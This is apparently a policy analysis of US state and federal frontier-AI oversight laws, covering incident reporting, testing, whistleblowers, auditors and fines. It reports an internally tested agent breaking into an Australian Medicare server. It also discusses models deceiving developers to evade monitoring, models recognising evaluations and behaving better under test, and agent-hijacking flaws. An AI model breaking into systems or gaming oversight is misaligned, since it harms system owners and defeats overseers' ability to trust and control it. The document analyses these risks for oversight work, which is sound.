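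These reports cover only models that a developer makes available to others, so the public gets no report on a powerful model that a company uses solely for its own research. Instead, the state gets a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment the company has made of catastrophic risks from internal use.

Companies may black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. A reader will therefore know that something is missing but may not be able to tell whether it matters, as with METR's report on Anthropic. None of the three laws expressly gives the office that receives the documents a general right to see the unredacted text, though Illinois will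 let independent auditors see it from 2028.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework duty from 1 January 2028 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| "Large" developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened | Same as New York |
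| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or another schedule the office accepts | Same as New York |
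| First annual summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

The date when incident reporting starts in Illinois is slightly unclear. BillTrack50 gives 1 January 2027 for the Act as a whole, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no later date for incident reports. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read to mean that the reports, like the frameworks, start in 2028.

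### What counts as an incident

The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois matter less than the definition of a "critical safety incident", which is the same in all three states. A developer has to report an event only if it fits one of four descriptions:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person is killed or injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, comes true and causes harm
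- the developer loses control of a model and a person is killed or injured
- a model deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe (tests designed to provoke such deception don't count)

Only the last of these can happen without anyone being hurt or property being destroyed. A company need not report the theft of a frontier model's weights as an incident until the theft leads to an injury or a catastrophe, even though it could give a hostile government the model permanently.

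A narrow definition of what must be reported keeps the number of reports manageable. Developers run enormous numbers of tests in which models misbehave, and an emergency office that received a report on each one would soon stop reading them. But the people who wrote these laws wanted early warning, which requires overseers to hear about near misses.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It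 read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server.

OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records, and the Medicare portal held only aggregate figures. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, but the government was much angrier about how it found out.

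Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delay in reporting the breach through nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching back through billions of test and training runs. The company waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It emailed an inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

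TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that 84 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's email. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the last month of that delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, since the company had to establish what the agent had done on someone else's server, but it is less clear why OpenAI had to finish checking before it warned the server's owner.

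California's law was in force throughout, but it probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. The agent did carry out something like an unsupervised cyberattack, which the law mentions, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Although the agent got round Services Australia's defences, there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI.

If the breach had counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services by about 27 August. If the New York and Illinois rules had been in force, their deadline would have been about 15 August. OpenAI took about seven weeks to notice the breach, and neither deadline would have shortened that time, because both run from when the developer learns of an incident. A company that monitors its models poorly may therefore have less to report than one that monitors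 them well. The closest remedy is the requirement that a company's framework explain how it identifies incidents.

None of the three laws would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. California lets its officials pass a report to the federal government, which could then have alerted Australia. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets its new office share reports with "other governmental entities", but doesn't specify whether they include foreign ones. All three states also exempt incident reports from public-records requests.

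New York's office will be able to consider further reporting requirements by regulation, so it might cover near misses without a new statute. In a case like this, a duty to notify the owner of any computer system that an agent enters without permission would be more useful, and it would apply regardless of how many people were hurt. The report would also have to reach someone competent to handle it, since even a 72-hour deadline does little good if the report sits in a general inbox. The three state laws at least require officials to set up a dedicated reporting channel and review what developers send.

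Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks governments should first consider enforcing existing laws, such as those against breaking into computers (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). Australia is examining whether OpenAI committed an offence when its agent breached Medicare. But police can investigate only the break-ins they hear about, and the government's own systems failed to detect this one.

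### Government testers

An overseer that tests a model does not have to rely on the developer's description of it. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute both test models, but only with companies' consent. In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

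An overseer can get much more access than a customer does. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI describes giving the British testers versions of its systems with some safeguards switched off, along with non-public details of how the safeguards worked. The testers sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined these flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

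Those results are good evidence that voluntary testing can make a product safer, but weaker evidence that it can restrain a company, because OpenAI had a strong reason to fix a flaw that endangered its own customers. A company that expected testers to find its model too dangerous to sell could decline to submit it.

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 added the voluntary 30-day review to these arrangements. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure are among those with 60 days to act on it (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The order also encourages companies to give early access to "trusted partners" outside government, so that these partners can find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers find them (Davis Wright Tremaine,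 2026).

The order is mainly about cybersecurity, so it offers less help to an overseer worried about biological weapons or loss of control. It also explicitly rules out requiring a licence or approval before release. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version over concerns that it would make American AI companies less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Officials who examine a model must respect confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, according to the text quoted in NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026), so the public may never learn what they found.

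Either side can end the arrangement. A company can withhold its next model without breaking the law, and this or a later president can revoke the order. But a company may hesitate to refuse a government that can restrict its models through export controls, as Anthropic found in June. This pressure may secure access, but it depends on how officials feel about the company. The British institute has no comparable leverage over American developers.

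### What a test result can show

Tests give much stronger evidence of what a model can do than of what it cannot. If a model breaks into a replica of a bank's network, testers know it has that ability. If it fails, they may have given it poor tools, too little time or badly worded instructions, and a determined criminal might still get it to succeed.

Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models, also become less useful once the best models pass nearly every task. The results then no longer show which of these models is more capable or how far their abilities extend beyond the test. METR has had to move to harder tasks, on which public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours. Harder tasks take longer to write and check, so testers have more work as models improve.

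After a test, developers may train a model further, connect it to new tools or relax a safeguard that customers dislike. The state laws require a new report when a company releases a "substantially modified" version, but let the company define what counts as substantial in its framework. A review in the month before release would also probably not have prevented the Medicare breach, because OpenAI was using that agent internally and without its normal safeguards.

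Many models now suspect when someone is testing them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test may behave better than in ordinary use, so good behavior in a test is only weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Bad behavior in a test is still informative, as when the Medicare agent attacked a real government server during an internal evaluation.

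### Employees who speak up

Employees can tell an overseer about things that documents and tests would not reveal, such as a safety assessment that managers ignored. California's law forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee", meaning someone whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the transparency law or is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. An engineer in another department who found the same evidence would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

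The employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give whoever uses it monthly updates and normally show the complaints to directors every quarter. If the employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This demanding standard helps employees because employers rarely write down an unlawful motive.

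Illinois copied much of this but left out the rule on evidence. Its Act also gives individuals no right to sue and does not include retaliation among the violations that carry a fine. An employee who faced retaliation would probably need to use the state's older Whistleblower Act to get a remedy. New York's law has no section on whistleblowers. Earlier drafts had one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

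On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

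Both accounts could be partly true. A company needs rules about confidential information, but managers can enforce them in a way that scares people out of talking to evaluators. Even if Korbak is right about the reason, the California law would probably not settle the matter in the researchers' favour, because METR is not on the list of people an employee may safely disclose to. The law would have protected a covered employee who took a sufficiently serious concern to the Attorney General.

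Adding approved outside evaluators to the list would close part of this gap. Companies would reasonably want those evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential, and might share less with them if any employee could lawfully tell them more. But researchers who work with an evaluator every week are more likely to mention a concern to that evaluator than to call a state prosecutor.

### Journalists and outside scorekeepers

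Campaign groups and journalists have no right to enter a laboratory, so they mostly collect what companies disclose and put it in a form that others can use. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, publishes grades for developers in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. They drew on public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. A panel of eight independent experts then assigned the grades.

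Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek received Ds, and Alibaba Cloud a D−. No company scored above a D for "existential safety", which covers companies' plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's.

The grades give companies a reason to publish more, and they let a legislator with no technical staff see which firms disclose least. They are a poor measure of how safe a company's models are. OpenAI earned its joint-highest grade six months before its agent entered the Medicare portal. A careful but secretive developer would do badly, while one with an impressive framework might do well even if its engineers ignored the framework. The grades also depend a good deal on the experts' judgement, particularly for existential safety, which has no agreed grading method.

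Journalists can sometimes learn more from a government's records. ABC News obtained the email that OpenAI had sent to Services Australia. A fuller timeline became public on 23 November, when the responsible minister released the government's correspondence after Senator Fatima Payman requested it. The documents embarrassed the Australian government as well as OpenAI, because they showed how slowly officials had passed on the warning. In California, however, journalists cannot use public-records requests to obtain incident reports filed under SB 53. The state's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, will combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names.

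## Independent auditors and licensed verifiers

A government that lacks the staff to examine AI developers can require them to hire private bodies to do it, much as public companies hire accountants to audit their books. Officials still decide what the private bodies must look for and who is qualified to do the work. Illinois will require these checks from 2028, California has set up a voluntary scheme, and the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers for the largest developers. Under all three, the developer chooses and pays whoever checks it.

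### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance audit checks whether a company did what the law or its own framework requires, while an adequacy assessment checks whether the remaining risk is low enough. Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons and to have a senior manager approve the results. A compliance auditor would look for the test records and the manager's signature. If both existed, the company would pass, even if the tests were too easy to reveal a dangerous model. Someone assessing adequacy would ask whether the tests were hard enough and whether the safeguards would stop a determined user.

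Compliance is much easier to judge than adequacy, because an auditor can check it by comparing records with promises. Judging adequacy requires estimates that nobody can make with much confidence. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require weighing a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, which means estimating the probability and size of both. If a verifier thought a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an epidemic that killed a million people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths, and the model's medical benefits might well save more lives than that. If the chance were 1 in 100, the expected toll would be 10,000. Two competent verifiers could honestly differ by that much, because there are no past AI-assisted epidemics on which to base an estimate.

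A compliance audit is still worth having, because it stops a company from publishing an impressive framework and then ignoring it.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, is the first American law to make frontier developers hire outside auditors. It applies to those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must retain an auditor from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after first passing that threshold, whichever is later, and repeat the audit every year.

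Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, under the rules on independence, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the findings. The auditor must also have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

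The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company may require the auditor to read this material on company premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions protect trade secrets and model weights, but an auditor who cannot keep notes may struggle to defend a critical finding if the company disputes it.

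The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, explain any significant departures and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the managers responsible for safety have enough authority to do the job. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General. A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

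Illinois will let a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's rules if the state emergency agency judges the two equivalent. California and New York have similar provisions, but only for incident reports. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that in Illinois the federal standard must also match the state's requirements for risk assessment and independent audits. A developer could not avoid the audit by following a federal law that only required disclosure.

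### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of check. Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) that it grew out of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft would have had licensed verifiers examine both compliance and adequacy at large developers. Under the bill, any competent auditor could do the yearly compliance audit, on nearly the same terms as in Illinois, but only a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) could assess adequacy at the very large developers.

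To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the bill text published by Rep. Trahan's office, the plan must describe the applicant's tests and methods, how the applicant would keep them up to date and get developers to correct problems, and its staff's qualifications. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

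The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan turned out to be misleading, if it departed seriously from the plan, if it lost its independence, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the licence if the IVO verified a model that failed to meet the bill's standard, unless the IVO had already identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to carry out. This exception is well designed because it gives an IVO a strong reason to document the faults it finds.

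The summary from Rep. Trahan's office says IVOs would have access to unredacted material "at any time". The bill is slightly weaker, since it requires "timely access upon request" and lets the developer impose reasonable security rules. The IVO would have to describe in its report any material limits on what it could see, including those imposed by the security rules.

An IVO would report its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the proposed fixes were good enough. If new evidence overturned an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report that within seven days of reaching its conclusion. The bill would require imminent catastrophic risks to be referred to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

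Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time prevents the developer from negotiating over a finished report before the government sees it. In Illinois, the state will see only what the developer forwards after redacting the report.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the market for IVOs. It would count the licensed organisations, judge whether they had enough capacity and look for threats to their independence. In September 2026 Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the bill in November and thought a package containing it might reach the House floor in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In its current form, the bill would displace Illinois's audit requirement.

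### Regulatory markets

The idea of licensed verifiers draws heavily on regulatory markets, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, the government would set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The government would supervise the regulators instead of writing detailed technical rules for the companies.

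For self-driving cars, for example, a government might set a maximum accident rate. One private regulator might meet it by inspecting software, and another by continuously monitoring cars on the road. They would compete on price and convenience, but not on safety, because a regulator whose clients had too many accidents would lose its licence. Regulators would therefore have an incentive to find cheaper and better ways to check a technology that officials understand poorly.

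The proposal works best where failures are frequent enough to measure. A government can count road accidents every year and compare one regulator's clients with another's, but it cannot do the same with engineered epidemics. A careful regulator and a careless one would probably both have a perfect record until a disaster happened. Officials would therefore have to inspect the regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise the government had hoped to buy.

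*Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to examine how a government should reward private regulators. In its model, paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour can backfire. Companies learn to behave well when their regulator is vigilant, so a vigilant regulator catches nobody and earns nothing. The paper recommends paying regulators routinely and withholding the money when the government finds they missed something they should have caught. This is sensible, but it assumes the government can discover what the regulators missed.

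### How California's scheme became voluntary

Under the March 2025 version of California's SB 813, the state Attorney General would designate private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone, the certificate would be a complete defence in court unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the victim's family could hold neither the company nor the software's developer liable. The committee also warned that certifiers competing for business would have a reason to lower their standards. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring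 the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself and thought only a handful of bodies would qualify.

Supporters hoped legal protection would persuade companies to accept outside scrutiny voluntarily. In April 2025 the bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken that protection. Certification would instead create a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence.

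Later versions dropped the presumption. By June 2026 the bill would have created a state commission to write one set of standards for legal compliance and a stricter set for advanced safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough to cover every use of AI, from hospitals to power grids. Legislators then removed the commission as well.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework", and developers do not have to hire an IVO. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as IVOs. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider their expertise, methods and independence, and develop procedures for suspending or removing them.

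If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California wanted in 2025. They argued that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards, and that bad standards should not protect the company.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the internal controls that California law requires for AI systems must first join a public register. The public will be able to report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

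Registered auditors may not review their own work, and an auditing firm may not assign someone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final wording, given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit. A developer could therefore hire a friendly auditor the week after the audit ended. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

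The two laws create a supply of auditors before there is much legal demand for them. As of July 2026, California had not enacted any of several proposals to require independent AI audits, including one in an early version of SB 53. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that she expects more required audits to follow. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction but would prefer a federal requirement.

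### When leniency pays

An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. Leniency benefits the auditor financially when

V > p × L

where V is the value of keeping the client, p is the chance that someone detects the leniency, and L is what the auditor loses if that happens.

Suppose an auditor expects $20 million in future profit from a developer, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing that business by 50 percentage points. The expected loss from a critical report, V, is then $10 million. If the government would detect a lenient report 5% of the time, and detection would cost the auditor $50 million in penalties and lost work, the expected loss from a lenient report, p × L, is $2.5 million. The auditor would therefore be $7.5 million better off on average by writing the lenient report.

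The government could remove the gain by raising the chance of detection to 20% or the penalty to $200 million. It could also reduce V by having a public body choose the auditor and pay its fee. The developer could not then punish a critical report by hiring someone else, so V would fall close to zero and even a 5% chance of detection would be enough.

Many auditors will be honest even when dishonesty would be more profitable, so the inequality describes a temptation and does not predict what any particular auditor will do. It explains why it is not enough to ban paying for a favourable result, as Illinois, California and the FRONTIER Act all do. The developer can pay the same fee whatever the auditor finds and then choose a different auditor the next year.

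The FRONTIER Act would keep the penalty for IVOs fairly low. Victims of a catastrophe could not sue a licensed IVO, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This protection has a good reason: claims from one disaster could exceed everything an IVO owned, and few organisations would take on the work unprotected. But it leaves loss of the licence as the main punishment. The bill forbids IVOs to knowingly misrepresent important facts in their reports, but its fines apply to developers.

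### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict of interest comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

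The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into a treatment group of 233 and a control group of 240. The control plants kept the old system. For the treatment plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers revisited some of the plants without warning to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

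Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Plants audited under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most.

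The trial was large and randomised, and it measured actual pollution as well as what auditors reported. Its main limitation is that every plant in the treatment group got the whole package, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors randomly, paying them centrally or repeating their measurements. Pollution fell partly because the regulator could punish plants with very high readings, so more honest reports would have achieved less if nobody had acted on them.

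### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest, and the accuracy of their work was harder to check. Banks that bundled home loans into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. Many investors could buy only highly rated securities, so banks had a strong incentive to look for an agency that would give a top rating.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the 2008 crisis, reported in 2011 that the rating agency Moody's had given its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities given that rating in 2006. Competition does not seem to have helped. In a study of company debt, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that ratings from the two largest agencies became more generous and less informative as a third,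 Fitch, gained market share. Regulatory markets could have the same problem, because companies would also choose among the competing private bodies that judge them.

The bad ratings came partly from conflicts of interest, but the agencies' models also relied on data from a period when house prices had not fallen sharply across the whole country. An honest agency could therefore have made many of the same mistakes. AI verifiers also face conflicts of interest and must estimate the chance of something that has not happened before.

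Congress considered a remedy much like Gujarat's. In 2010 it told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system in which a public board would assign credit rating agencies to complex securities. The commission completed the study but never introduced the system, and issuers still choose and pay for most ratings.

### Applying these lessons to AI

None of the American AI schemes adopts the whole Gujarat package. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because it would let the Under Secretary order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings.

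| | Gujarat trial | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act IVO | California IVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | Researchers, at random | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer, if it wants one |
| Who pays | A central fund | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who repeats the work | Independent engineers, at random | Nobody routinely | Another assessor, if the Under Secretary orders it | Nobody routinely |

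Central payment would be the easiest change to copy. Illinois will divide the cost of administering its Act among large developers, and it could collect auditors' fees the same way. Anthropic's policy proposals include pooled or government funding for evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). Anthropic also wants evaluators to be free to publish their disagreements with a developer, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. Both proposals would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they examine.

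Random assignment is harder, because it requires a pool of auditors who could all do the job. Latham & Watkins expect the competence and independence rules to considerably limit the number of candidates in Illinois. Accounting firms know how to audit but may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may never have conducted a formal audit or may be too close to the developers. Business groups lobbying against AB 1405 called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". These groups had an interest in saying so, but Latham & Watkins, who advise companies on compliance, describe a similar shortage.

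The work may require fairly few people. METR's study of Anthropic took four researchers 11 weeks and concentrated on one question. At that rate, studying three dangers at each of six developers would take about 800 researcher-weeks, or roughly 17 people for a year. Continuous assessment would take more. The harder task is finding people who understand frontier models well enough and do not hope to work for the companies that make them.

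With only three or four qualified organisations, a lottery would keep assigning the same auditors to the same developers. An auditor might also go easy on a developer in the hope of selling it other services. A public body could still improve on the present arrangement by choosing the auditor itself, rotating auditors every few years and forbidding them to sell anything else to the companies they audit.

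Repeat checks should work well for compliance, since a second auditor can examine the same records and see whether the first missed something. They will work less well for adequacy, because Gujarat's engineers could measure the smoke from the same chimney again, but a second AI verifier who reached a different conclusion might just have made different assumptions. The government could at least have the second verifier rerun the first one's tests of the model's abilities, though tests cannot prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

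The shortage also weakens the threat of losing a licence. If only two IVOs existed, revoking one licence would leave the other to assess every very large developer, and an official might tolerate poor work to avoid that. The FRONTIER Act would let IVOs subcontract specialised tasks, so small expert groups could contribute without running a whole assessment. But the requirement for very large developers to retain an IVO would not begin until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO able to take on a client, so it would never begin if nobody qualified.

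## Powers to penalise, restrict and halt

An auditor or verifier who finds a serious fault in a model can usually only report it. Officials and judges then decide how to respond. Depending on the law, they may be able to publicise the fault, order the company to fix it, fine the company, restrict the model's release, or stop the company from training the model or using it internally.

An overseer can publish its findings at almost no expense, and a company that sells to banks and hospitals has good reason to fear the publicity. But customers may not understand a technical finding, and publishing details of a flaw before the company has repaired it helps attackers.

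An order to fix the fault is stronger if a court will enforce it, because a developer that ignored it would be defying a court as well as a regulator. Under the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would license verifiers, the federal Attorney General could ask a judge for an injunction against a very large developer that broke the verification rules. State attorneys general who had signed up to receive the verifiers' reports could do the same.

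### When a fine is large enough to matter

Latham & Watkins compares the maximum fines in the three state laws, which are fixed amounts. The EU's maximum depends on the company's worldwide turnover. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, several bills in Congress would impose daily fines, including one that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September 2026 to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department.

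| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, banned uses of AI | In force | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million |
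| FRONTIER Act | Bill | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| Schatz and Warner's bill | Bill | $250,000 per violation per day |

Illinois's $1 million maximum penalty for a first violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.02% for a company with annual revenue of $5 billion.

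Daily fines add up faster. A company with annual revenue of $5 billion takes in about $13.7 million a day, so a daily fine of $1 million is about 7% of its revenue. Whether that deters the company depends, as with a lenient auditor, on how much it gains from breaking the rules and how likely it is to be caught.

Suppose this company could earn an extra $40 million by releasing a model 30 days early, without finishing a risk assessment that the law requires. If Illinois treated this as one first violation, the company would gain at least $39 million even if it were certain to be caught. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single violation lasting 30 days would cost up to $30 million, so the company would still gain at least $10 million. The EU could fine it up to $150 million, which would remove the expected profit if the chance of receiving the full fine were above about 27%.

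The American totals would be higher if a prosecutor found several violations in the same release, and bad publicity and lawsuits would add to the cost. But fixed fines matter less as a company grows, and $1 million a day would be a negligible expense for a company ten times larger. The EU's percentage-based fines rise with revenue, though a start-up with an advanced model and few sales could be fined at most €15 million.

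The penalties for defying an emergency order are more serious. A $10 million penalty is about 73% of the imaginary company's daily revenue, and the Kill Switch Act's $20 million is about 146%. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully broke an emergency order, or wilfully directed someone else to, could also go to prison for up to ten years, a sentence that an executive could not pass on to shareholders.

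### What the EU has done with its powers

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but so far it appears to have used only its power to ask for information.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. These requests come before any formal proceedings and are not findings that a company broke the law. On 2 December, Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers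 from the AI Office's first requests for information* still treated the requests as the main evidence of what the office expects, and no fine or restriction on a general-purpose model has become public.

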